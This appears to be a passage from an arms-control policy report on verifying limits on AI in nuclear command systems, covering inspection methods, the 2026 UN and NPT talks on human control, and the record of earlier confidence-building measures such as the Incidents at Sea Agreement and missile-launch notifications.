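**Managed access** means letting inspectors see part of a facility while the host keeps the rest hidden. Mittelsteadt adapted it to software. The host divides a system into "quarantine zones", which stay secret, and "verification zones", which inspectors can examine. Inspectors assume that the quarantine zones contain AI. Commands enter a verification zone only through a checkpoint, a fairly short program that accepts them from approved sources. Mittelsteadt had machines such as armed drones in mind, but the method would also suit a ban on automatic launch. Inspectors would not need to see the warning software if they could confirm that launch orders came only from a console that people operated.

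The method could not enforce a limit on decision support, because a warning program affects a launch through the people who read its output, and no checkpoint can control what they have read. It would also require militaries to redesign their systems, and Mittelsteadt accepts that greater openness would make them more vulnerable to cyberattack.

A neutral agency could carry out the inspections and report only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the trade-off in principle. In practice, both sides would have to believe that no intelligence service had infiltrated the agency, and the Iraqi case gives them reason to doubt it.

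**Demonstrations on stand-in systems** would keep foreigners away from the real ones. A host could build a copy of a warning centre without the secret data, feed it a false alarm, and let foreign officers watch how the crew responded. The officers might learn a lot about the host's procedures, but they could not confirm that the real centre worked the same way. The INF detector, by contrast, measured actual missiles. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says researchers still have to solve technical problems before countries can show each other that their AI systems have agreed properties.

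Cryptographic proofs might help connect the copy with the original. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody can easily reconstruct the file from the string. Inspectors could examine a program once, keep its hash and compare it with a new one on each visit. A match would show that the program had not changed. Inspectors could also compare hashes from the real centre and the stand-in, and a match would show that both used the same code.

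Inspectors could not use a matching hash to detect a second program on another computer. Every security update would change the hash, so the host would have to invite the inspectors back or leave a known flaw unrepaired. The inspectors would also need some assurance that the host had hashed the program it really used.

In "confidential computing", a secure chip runs a mutually approved test on software that stays encrypted, then releases only the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined. But both sides have to trust the chip, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break into current versions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the connection between a whole data centre and the outside world. In NC3,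 that connection might carry warnings or launch orders, and commanders would worry that a foreign monitoring device could delay them.

**Whistleblowers and intelligence** could catch violations that inspectors would miss, and neither requires new technology. But Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblower programmes would be reliable for small systems, because few people need to know about such systems. People who work in nuclear command have also passed security checks and could face severe punishment for talking. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute, and a treaty cannot plan for that kind of event. Intelligence services could break into a rival's command network to look for banned software, but this would violate the proposed non-interference pledge and might look like preparation for an attack.

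Managed access, repeated hashing, confidential computing and monitoring of data links all require giving foreigners or their equipment access to a nuclear command system. No nuclear-armed state has publicly granted such access. States could start with declarations, documents and demonstrations that do not require it, but these might do little to distinguish an honest government from one that cheats carefully.

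### Limiting things that satellites can see

States could avoid the problem of verifying software by limiting how quickly they can launch. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. They could, for example, keep mobile launchers in their bases and store warheads away from missiles. A faulty warning program would then be less dangerous, because somebody would probably discover the mistake while soldiers were preparing the weapons.

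Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who considered verification effective if it exposed a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Limits on readiness, such as storing warheads apart from their missiles, can meet that standard because moving the warheads back might take hours or days and satellites could spot the convoys. In the worked example, observers need a 60% chance of detecting a violation, so if they could detect one 70% of the time from outside, they would not have to send inspectors.

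A missile in a silo looks the same whether or not its crew could fire it within minutes, so the two sides would have to agree on a physical change, such as removing its warhead, to make its readiness visible. They could also demonstrate launch procedures during exercises, but that would not prove that crews followed the same procedures at other times.

Limits on visible forces also let states keep competing in capabilities that are harder to observe. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but they could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies and kept competing in both. A limit on readiness would similarly let states keep improving the AI they use to track each other's launchers. China might then feel less safe keeping its launchers in their bases.

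In a crisis, a state might move its launchers to protect them from air attack, and its rival would interpret the move as a violation. A CBM such as advance notice of the move could help. Like an incident notice, it would give the rival something to check by satellite, here whether any warheads had followed the launchers. CBMs for AI will probably work best when they include something the other side can observe, even if it is not the AI itself.

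### Rules a state may want to keep anyway

A government that lets AI launch its weapons risks starting a nuclear war by accident, so it may gain little from secretly breaking a ban. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate nuclear launch to machines, now or in the future. In the worked example, suppose automatic launch gave a state 5 points of advantage but added a risk of accidents that its leaders counted as a loss of 15. Cheating would then leave the state worse off even if nobody noticed, so *T* would be zero and the ban would need no inspectors.

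Coe and Vaynman set aside cases in which a state does not want a weapon, because such a state needs no deal to make it abstain. A ban on automating launch decisions could be useful even if no state intended to automate them, because rivals cannot be sure of each other's intentions. A government that does not want to automate its launch decision may fear that its enemy has done so, and may keep its own forces on higher alert as a result. The ban would be useful mainly for reassurance, which is also the purpose of CBMs.

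States also have selfish reasons to limit some kinds of warning software. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into a US nuclear command computer, which then reported an attack. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an AI system that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have classified the report as a real attack, because a realistic tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. Somebody had to look beyond the sensors to recognise the mistake. A military therefore protects itself by keeping an independent check on its warning software, even if no rival has asked it to.

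This argument is weaker for decision support as a whole, because leaders may expect real benefits from it. Suppose they value a faster warning tool at 30 points and put the added risk of error at 10. Their net gain from secretly using it is 20, so *T* is 20 / (20 + 20), or 50%, well above the 30% that the inspected state could safely allow. A deal would become possible only if they put the risk of error at about 22 points. They may well underestimate that risk, because serious false alarms are rare and a rival's faster missiles are a constant worry.

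Countries have different incentives even on automatic launch. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, presents an automated chain of command as something Russia needs and the United States does not. A government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders at the start of a war may well consider automatic retaliation worth the risk of an accident. That would give it a reason to cheat on a limit, so other countries would have reason to demand verification.

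Confidence-building measures can help most when each side already wants to avoid the same accident. A state that fears its own false alarms has little reason to lie about how it guards against them, and its rival benefits if the precautions work.

A government can safely welcome an unverified promise if a false one would leave it no worse off. If China said that no AI program could transmit a launch order, for example, the United States could take some comfort, but it would be unwise to give up a warning radar in return.

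## What UN talks on AI and nuclear command have produced

A year after the General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, UN talks have produced several meetings and repeated calls for human control, but no known change in how any nuclear-armed state uses AI in its command system. A year is a short time in diplomacy, and governments keep most of their work in this field secret. However, the resolution also called for public steps, such as publishing policies and making statements to disarmament forums, so outsiders can check whether any government took them.

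### The First Committee in 2026

The First Committee met in October and November 2026 with AI in nuclear command on its agenda for the first time, but it is unclear what it did with the item. As of early December, no public record of a new draft, a change in wording or a vote on the subject was easy to find, and no nuclear-armed state was known to have changed its position. UN records can take weeks to appear, so there may have been developments that were not yet public.

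The item lapses unless the Assembly renews it. If the sponsors submitted the same text and got roughly the same vote as in 2025, they would keep the item on the agenda without changing any state's position. If Pakistan, which supported one paragraph in 2025, voted for the whole text, it would be the first nuclear-armed state to do so.

Mexico may have some room to meet the Western complaint that the 2025 text ignored the benefits of AI. At a forum in New York on 29 November, Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, warned that fast software could leave leaders less time to deliberate, but accepted that AI might help them identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

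Sweden and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held a side event on military AI and nuclear escalation on the margins of the committee on 14 October, according to SIPRI (2026). The speakers came from the Swedish foreign ministry, SIPRI, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the UN's disarmament office, and none of them spoke for a nuclear-armed government. They discussed which uses of AI matter most for escalation, and whether the risks call for new measures or only for adapting old ones.

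A place on the agenda also doesn't guarantee much time. Resolution 80/23 shares the broad heading "General and complete disarmament" with dozens of other texts. In 2025, by the UN's count, the committee heard 471 statements in its thematic debates and adopted 63 texts, in five fewer meetings than planned. A delegation that wanted to avoid discussing AI in nuclear command could easily use its few minutes for another subject.

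On 2 November 2026 the committee approved a draft by Pakistan and Belarus on regional control of conventional arms, with 180 votes in favour. *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that India and Israel cast the only two votes against it, and that India cited cross-border security concerns. The vote bears on the idea that governments dislike standing alone, because India was evidently willing to be almost alone when a rival had written the text and its own security was at stake. India might find a Mexican text easier to accept, but nuclear command is at least as sensitive a subject as conventional arms.

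### The NPT conference in May

The 2026 review conference of the NPT was in some ways a better place to raise the subject, because all the P5 and nearly every state without nuclear weapons belong to the treaty. It ended on 22 May without an agreed final document, like the previous two conferences in 2015 and 2022. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concluded that the conference had failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, despite growing debate about it.

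The lack of a final document in 2026 is weak evidence that any government would have rejected a sentence on human control by itself, because a single party can block the entire document over one paragraph. Russia blocked the 2022 document over passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

It was still a missed opportunity. The P5 have never jointly endorsed such a sentence, and at the conference they could have done so together with the non-nuclear states. Even vague wording would have given diplomats something to quote at the next preparatory meeting.

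The conference gave individual governments a chance to state their positions. The American and Russian national reports each included a sentence on the human role in nuclear decisions. These reports are the closest thing so far to the voluntary information that Resolution 80/23 requested.

### The call from the prohibition treaty's members

The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) met at UN headquarters in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The treaty's 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure that their weapons are under human control, and warned of the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. According to the Associated Press story *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), carried by 95.5 WSB, 26 states that have signed but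 not ratified the treaty and 46 observers also attended, bringing the total to 147.

The audience was wide, but the call came largely from governments that had already made it. The six states that submitted the draft of Resolution 80/23 in October 2025 all belong to the treaty. Repeating a demand in a second forum keeps it under discussion, but when the same group repeats it, the norm does not spread to new states.

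The rest of the declaration would also have made it hard for a nuclear-armed state to welcome the call for human control. According to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), a Jiji Press report, the parties challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", urged every other state to join the treaty, and promised dialogue with states outside it. A government that relies on deterrence could accept the sentence on human control and reject most of the others, but the parties did not offer that sentence separately.

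Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told reporters that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers even though they did not attend. She pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had just expanded its law on compensation for victims of its own tests. Both governments may have timed these steps with the conference in mind. But legislation normally takes months to prepare, so the conference is unlikely to have caused the French change on its own. Neither step affects how Britain or France commands its nuclear forces.

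The Arms Control Association was less satisfied. In *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), its statement to the conference, Libby Flatoff credited the treaty with strengthening norms against nuclear threats and testing, but said it "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states". Her criticism carries some weight because the association shares the treaty's goal. Flatoff asked the parties to demand that the P5 start technical talks on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear and dual-use military systems, and report regularly on their progress. This request is more specific than the demand for human control, and states could raise it in ordinary diplomatic contacts with the P5.

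### The wider talks on military AI

The UN has moved further on military AI in general. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) traces the process to a 2024 resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect views from states and others and write a report. Resolution 80/58, the companion to Resolution 80/23, then set up informal exchanges to discuss that report, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls them the first such gathering under UN auspices.

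The informal exchanges were designed cautiously. According to the agenda, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the first session was meant only to establish a shared baseline for the discussion. The mandate asked states to share their perspectives on opportunities, challenges, proposals for norms and next steps. The mandate paragraph, which UNODA reproduces, does not mention nuclear weapons. Afterwards, UNODA was to send the First Committee a "written factual summary". States did not have to negotiate a text, so none had to make concessions, and no one could later hold a government to an agreed conclusion.

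More nuclear-armed states supported this modest format than supported Resolution 80/23. Four of the nine voted against holding the exchanges. The other five (China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom) presumably voted in favour, since the UN does not list them as opposing or abstaining.

Ambassador Charanjeet Singh of India told the meeting that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. He also called for human judgement and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle", which would include design and testing as well as use. India had already called human judgement essential the previous October, so the statement confirmed its position in a second UN forum. Singh was talking about military AI in general and made no promise about nuclear command.

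Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy saw more potential in the meeting than in its immediate results. They wrote in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) that the exchanges could grow into one permanent forum for a subject now spread across many initiatives, but they expected this to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to develop norms together. A single forum would help small delegations, which cannot follow every meeting, but nuclear command could get even less time than it does now.

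One of those initiatives is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain that governments organise outside the UN. Vestner and Cleobury's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* lists meetings in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The hosts of the first two, the Netherlands and South Korea, later took the subject to the General Assembly.

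The Seoul text has the same scope as the Western promise of 2022 and contains the strongest commitment on nuclear weapons from any of these wider meetings. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan endorsed it. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the text.

At the next summit, in A Coruña in 2026, only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations, compared with about sixty that had endorsed the Seoul text in 2024 (Ermert, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). The two texts differ, and refusing to sign the second did not withdraw any earlier endorsement. Still, the drop suggests that support for even non-binding texts on military AI can shrink within eighteen months, a period in which supporters of gradual norm-building would have hoped for growth.

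### Did the talks cause any of the pledges?

Several nuclear-armed states have promised human control, but most of their promises came before the General Assembly asked for any.

| Date | Statement | After Resolution 80/23? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States promise human control in a paper for the NPT conference | No |
| September 2024 | Pakistan endorses the Seoul text | No |
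| November 2024 | The United States and China affirm human control in Lima | No |
| By May 2026 | The United States reports to the NPT conference that it keeps a human in the loop | Yes, but the policy dates from 2022 |
| By May 2026 | Russia reports that human judgment has a "decisive role" | Yes |
| June 2026 | India calls for human judgement in military AI | Yes, but India had said much the same before |
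| November 2026 | Trump and Xi reach an oral understanding on military AI | Yes, but in talks between the two countries |

Russia, which voted against the resolution, is the only P5 state that plausibly made a pledge because of it. It had the most left to do of the five when the Assembly asked for published policies. Within about six months, it made a statement in a relevant forum that, on paper, partly met the request.

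Russia's wording gives reason to doubt that it was responding to the resolution. The Assembly wanted states to declare that humans will control AI-enabled command systems and that these systems will not start a decision by themselves. Neither commitment appears in Russia's wording. A government answering the resolution would probably have borrowed some of its language, or at least explained why it preferred its own. No nuclear-armed government is known to have cited the resolution as its reason for publishing anything.

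Russia would have had a reason and an occasion to write about human judgment even without Resolution 80/23. In 2024, Washington had publicly invited Russia to make such a promise, and the P5 were submitting national reports to NPT meetings long before the General Assembly discussed AI.

How much the resolution mattered depends on how likely Russia was to include the sentence anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the resolution raised the chance from 50% to 60%. If it never discouraged Russia from including the sentence, it made the difference in (60 − 50) / 60, or one in six, of the cases in which the sentence appears. If it instead raised the chance from 5% to 15%, it made the difference in two cases out of three. Nobody knows the true figures, but Russia's other reasons for making a statement suggest that the first example is closer to reality.

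Multilateral meetings may have more effect than the resolution alone suggests. The Western, Pakistani and Russian promises all came at an NPT conference or the Seoul summit, which gave officials a deadline and an audience. The governments probably settled the substance at home, but without the meetings, some might have published their policies later, in vaguer terms or not at all.

Setbacks, like successes, may have causes outside the talks. The United States turned against the UN's work on military AI in 2025, after a new president had taken office. The change of president explains the reversal better than anything that happened in the talks.

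The evidence would be clearer if a government cited the resolution, adopted its phrase about systems not starting decisions by themselves, or disclosed a practice it had kept secret. A disclosure would be the most convincing, because a government that only wanted good publicity could repeat an old promise instead.

### Two readings of the same year

In January 2026, the RSIS analysts Mennesson and Harjani, who value the resolution as a platform for dialogue, called the nuclear-armed states' votes unsurprising. By that standard, supporters can cite the issue's place on the agenda and the fact that more states now discuss military AI at the UN. They can also cite Russia's statement, even if the resolution did not cause it, because it gives other governments a text to ask about.

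Patil and Rawat of the ORF were more reserved in April. They saw a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The deadlock at the NPT conference and the boycott of the TPNW conference mostly support their view. The four states that opposed the Geneva exchanges include the two with by far the largest nuclear arsenals.

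Sceptics can add that armed forces have not waited for a diplomatic agreement before pursuing AI. In October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces said that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", according to Kimball's July speech for the Arms Control Association. By March 2026 a new commander called it integral. Two statements by different officers are a poor measure of how much the software changed in between, but neither suggests that UN debate had slowed adoption.

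The talks may have encouraged restraint that outsiders cannot see, as supporters might argue. A ministry could have dropped a risky project partly because it expected awkward questions in New York. But without evidence this argument is weak, since it could be made for any talks that seemed to have no effect. It also doesn't apply to the requests that governments could only meet in public. If Britain or China had published a new doctrine on AI in nuclear command, the resolution's sponsors would have had strong reason to advertise it.

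The UN talks have not obviously displaced better ones. The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026, nine months after the Assembly adopted the resolution. Russia had argued that the P5 should discuss AI first, and some critics might fear that a UN debate would make rivals less willing to talk privately. UN meetings also cost money and take up small delegations' time, but these burdens are tiny compared with the harm of a nuclear accident, so even a small chance of influencing one of the nine nuclear-armed states could justify them.

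The two sides disagree most about how long to wait. Supporters have not set a date by which the talks should have changed something, so no lack of results could ever count against the talks. The third anniversary of the resolution, in December 2028, would be a reasonable time to judge. By then, at least one nuclear-armed state should have voted with the sponsors or sent them a report that goes beyond its existing pledge. If neither has happened, it will be hard to argue that the talks only need more time.

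## What earlier confidence-building measures and UN norms achieved

The UN debate on AI in nuclear command is only a year old, but rival states have used confidence-building measures since the 1960s, and the General Assembly has promoted weapons norms for as long. Some of these efforts changed how armed forces behaved, while others led to false reports or to years of meetings that produced no rule.

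### Accidents and false alarms

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on measures against accidental nuclear war. One article is very similar to what people now propose for AI. It requires each side to notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*). Urgent messages go over the hotline, which the two governments had set up in 1963 and, as Puscas notes, used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

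The agreement is legally binding and has no end date, but it doesn't provide for inspections. Each side judges for itself which safeguards it needs and whether an event is serious enough to report. That discretion made the agreement easy to sign, but it also makes compliance hard to judge because neither side can see the other's warning screens.

The known record of notifying rivals about false alarms is not encouraging. When a training tape set off the American alarm of November 1979, fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Jimmy Carter within days, after the alarm had become public. The Soviet Union is not known to have sent any notice about the 1983 alarm involving Stanislav Petrov, which became known abroad only in the 1990s. Officers dismissed both warnings within minutes, so each government could argue that no risk of war had arisen,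 but a rival that sees planes taking off needs an explanation even if the alarm was brief.

A notice can also get lost inside the government that receives it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket, having told Russia and other neighbours weeks earlier. The message did not reach the Russian warning crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile, and officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Any procedure for AI incidents would therefore have to get messages to the duty officers who watch the warning screens.

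The 1971 agreement does not depend on how a warning system works, so it would already cover an alarm raised by AI software. Washington and Moscow could use its consultations to agree, without a new treaty, on when such an alarm requires notification. France and the United Kingdom made similar agreements with Moscow in 1976 and 1977. The United States and China have no equivalent agreement.

### Incidents at sea

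The best evidence that a confidence-building measure can change behaviour comes from the US and Soviet navies. In the 1960s their ships bumped each other and their aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making repeated close passes of a US aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains and pilots to keep clear of each other, use standard signals and stop simulating attacks.

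*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents between American and Soviet forces fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

The figures are rough, since Pedrozo took them from an earlier article. Relations between the superpowers were also improving anyway in 1972. A review of a book by the naval historian David Winkler, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, mentions over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and its Soviet, Russian or Chinese counterparts. At 40 a year, the two superpowers alone would have reached 300 in under eight years. Either the numbers fell much further after 1974 or the two counts are based on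 different definitions of an incident.

The response to violations is more convincing evidence than the totals. The United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days in April 1980, when Soviet ships and aircraft harassed the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan four months earlier, and American officials considered postponing the yearly review of the agreement. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a Pentagon legal adviser objected because the review was the place to seek redress, and because the Soviets might use a delay to claim the agreement needed renegotiating. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks later, where they skipped the social programme but discussed the incidents.

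In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, told reporters that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a yearly meeting, "those practices stopped". The US Navy had also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. That September, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for a Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter had shot down. In the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the commander of the US Pacific Fleet at the time recalled that he told the Soviets "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and that they did. He was not a neutral witness, but his crews would have noticed if the harassment had continued.

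The agreement's wording was vague. Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but Washington insisted on general rules of conduct. A 2017 U.S. Naval Institute article described the dispute as still unresolved. This supports the argument that rivals can start with an imprecise phrase such as "human control". But the navies had photographs of each close pass, and their officers argued about them at a yearly meeting. Nobody outside a command centre could bring comparable evidence about its software to such a meeting.

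The U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement contains no rules for encounters between submarines, because the Americans insisted on leaving them out. Naval staffs negotiated it in only two nine-day sessions, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry. They might have needed far longer if they had tried to cover submarines, whose safety depends on staying hidden. Nuclear command systems also depend on secrecy, which makes them more like submarines than surface ships.

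The restraint also weakened with time. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. The U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* confirms that the two navies were still meeting, in Moscow in June 2016 and in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, and that such encounters were on the agenda. The meetings gave the Americans a place to complain, but the dangerous flights continued afterward.

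A similar arrangement with China has worked less well. In 1998 the United States and China set up regular consultations on safety at sea without agreeing on detailed rules. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost, and China held the American crew for eleven days. In 2009 Chinese vessels, including two cargo ships, obstructed the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, argued against copying the Soviet agreement, partly because China and the United States disagree about what foreign militaries may do in waters near China, and partly because navy rules would not bind the civilian vessels involved in most of the harassment. Moscow and Washington both wanted their fleets free to sail anywhere. Regular talks helped them apply rules they had already accepted, but could not replace such rules where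 rivals disagreed about what was allowed.

### Notice of missile launches

The 1988 launch notification agreement is the simplest of these measures. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area for any launch of a long-range missile from land or a submarine. The agreement is legally binding, though either side can leave with twelve months' notice. It has no inspections, which early-warning satellites make unnecessary.

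The negotiators limited how much a notice would reveal. For a missile fired from a submarine, the notifying side need only name a body of water or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area. It also decides how large an impact area to announce. The other side can therefore avoid mistaking the test for an attack without learning where to find the submarine.

Ronald Reagan proposed the notices in 1982, but the United States and the Soviet Union took six years to agree on them. Both sides drafted similar procedures as part of a larger treaty on long-range weapons, which they did not finish until 1991. In May 1988 the United States suggested signing a separate agreement on the notices, and the Soviets accepted within the month. Governments that get stuck on a broad agreement about AI could likewise sign a separate agreement on an incident procedure.

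The United States and Russia have kept notifying each other of ballistic missile launches despite the war in Ukraine and the end of all limits on their arsenals. New START expired in February 2026, but that August the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) described both countries as still fulfilling their 1988 notification agreement. The state broadcaster RT also reported that the Russian foreign ministry told journalists it sends Washington such notices on a mutual basis.

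Advance notice of missile launches has not become universal. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine launched what appeared to be a ballistic missile towards the Pacific. According to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026), the United States, Japan and 39 other countries responded by asking all relevant states for at least 24 hours' notice, and complained that recent testing in the Pacific had not followed standard practice. Russia, which already gives such notices to the United States, called the demand legally unsound and muddled, and said it did not consider the demand addressed to it. Even a simple, well-tested measure can cause disputes when a group of mostly Western-aligned countries presents it to outsiders as a demand.

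### India and Pakistan

In December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them every year. The agreement is legally binding but does not provide for inspections. The two governments have exchanged the lists every 1 January since 1992, including after their nuclear tests of 1998 and the Kargil war of 1999. The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the thirty-fifth in a row and came less than eight months after their latest fighting.

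India and Pakistan have a perfect record of participation, but that is little evidence that their lists are accurate. Each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete, and neither can check without revealing what its spies know. Neither country is known to have attacked a listed site, but both had strong reasons not to anyway, since fallout from a damaged reactor could drift across the border.

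India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material. It does not cover command centres, so India could fire missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centre in May 2025 without breaking the agreement. Extending it to nuclear command would require each government to tell the other what to avoid, which is also a problem for a ban on cyberattacks.

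On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two countries already had agreements on notice of ballistic missile tests and on accidents involving nuclear weapons, but neither clearly applied to a conventional cruise missile launched by accident. Pakistan complained that India had failed to inform it immediately. Two days after the launch, India publicly acknowledged the accident and blamed a technical malfunction. Governments could easily leave a similar gap if they define an "AI incident" too narrowly.

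### Legal force and inspections

The four agreements above are legally binding CBMs, and none provides for inspections. They therefore do not fit the common contrast between voluntary CBMs and binding, inspected treaties.

Some politically binding measures include inspections. In 1975, as Puscas recounts, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to voluntary exchanges about major military exercises in Europe. In Stockholm in 1986, they made such measures verifiable, and in 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk under rules that were not legally binding. Supporters of gradual norm-building hope for similar progress, since the voluntary notices led to inspections.

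The successor to those rules, the Vienna Document, did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That February, Ukraine used it to ask Russia about the troops massing on Ukraine's border. Russia did not explain them and stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine requested. The invasion began within two weeks. CBMs can correct a false impression of an attack, but they cannot restrain a government that intends one. Other governments could still treat Russia's silence as a warning.

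US presidents have been able to make binding confidence-building measures without Senate approval. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, is not a treaty under American law. An agreement with China on giving notice of AI incidents could take the same form. It would create a duty under international law without requiring Senate approval, which is one of the main obstacles to a formal treaty.

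### Reports from many states at once

Multilateral reporting has a weaker record than bilateral notices. Since 1987, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have been asked to submit yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. This commitment is politically binding, but nobody checks the reports systematically. In most years, fewer than half of the parties submitted one. In recent years about half have, or roughly 90 of more than 180 states.

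Participation is also a poor measure of honesty. The Soviet Union sent returns from the beginning while running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992, but the returns had not exposed it, and defectors did much more to reveal it. Reports on AI in nuclear command would have the same weakness.

The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles does better because others can observe what it covers. The Code is not legally binding, but its members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance and to make yearly declarations about their programmes. Membership has grown from 93 states to 145, according to the 41-country *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. However, the EU consortium points out that the Code sets no deadline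 for notices and does not firmly define which missiles and rockets require one.

Most of the Code's 145 members never launch anything, so membership requires almost nothing of them. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea remain outside. After China's July launch, the EEAS's *EU Statement on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* urged it to join. Even members have not always sent launch notices. Russia stopped in 2008 because the United States was not sending any, and the United States began only around 2010. Participation by the main launching states is therefore a better measure of the Code's effect than the number of members. The 118 votes for Resolution 80/23 are a similarly limited measure of its effect.

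### Weapons in orbit and anti-satellite tests

Supporters of UN norm-building can point to a clear success in outer space. On 17 October 1963 the General Assembly adopted by acclamation a resolution calling on all states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. A little over three years later, the Outer Space Treaty made this a legal duty, and no state is known to have broken it. Mexico, which led the drafting of Resolution 80/23, had proposed a treaty text on the subject in June 1963.

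The great powers had already agreed before the resolution passed, though. In September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, followed by President Kennedy, told the General Assembly that their countries were willing to keep nuclear weapons out of space, and the resolution welcomed their statements. Neither side saw much military use for a bomb in orbit, which would be less accurate and harder to control than a missile in a silo. The United States also believed its tracking systems could detect violations well enough without inspections.

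In 1963, the General Assembly turned parallel statements by the two superpowers into a rule for all states, which diplomats could then write into a treaty. It did not have to persuade the superpowers. Resolution 80/23 also followed statements by two major powers, as the American and Chinese presidents had affirmed human control a year earlier. But the United States voted against the resolution and China abstained, whereas both superpowers joined the consensus in 1963.

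The orbit rule also left a loophole. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested and deployed a missile that would enter a low orbit and come down before completing a full orbit. The United States concluded that this did not violate the treaty. A rule against letting AI "launch" nuclear weapons could leave a similar gap for systems like Perimeter.

The norm against destructive anti-satellite tests is more recent and faces more opposition. These tests blow up a satellite and scatter debris that can damage others for years. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop them, and that December the Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. They are the only countries besides the United States that have carried out such tests. The resolution is not legally binding, but violations are easy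 to detect because radars can track the debris.

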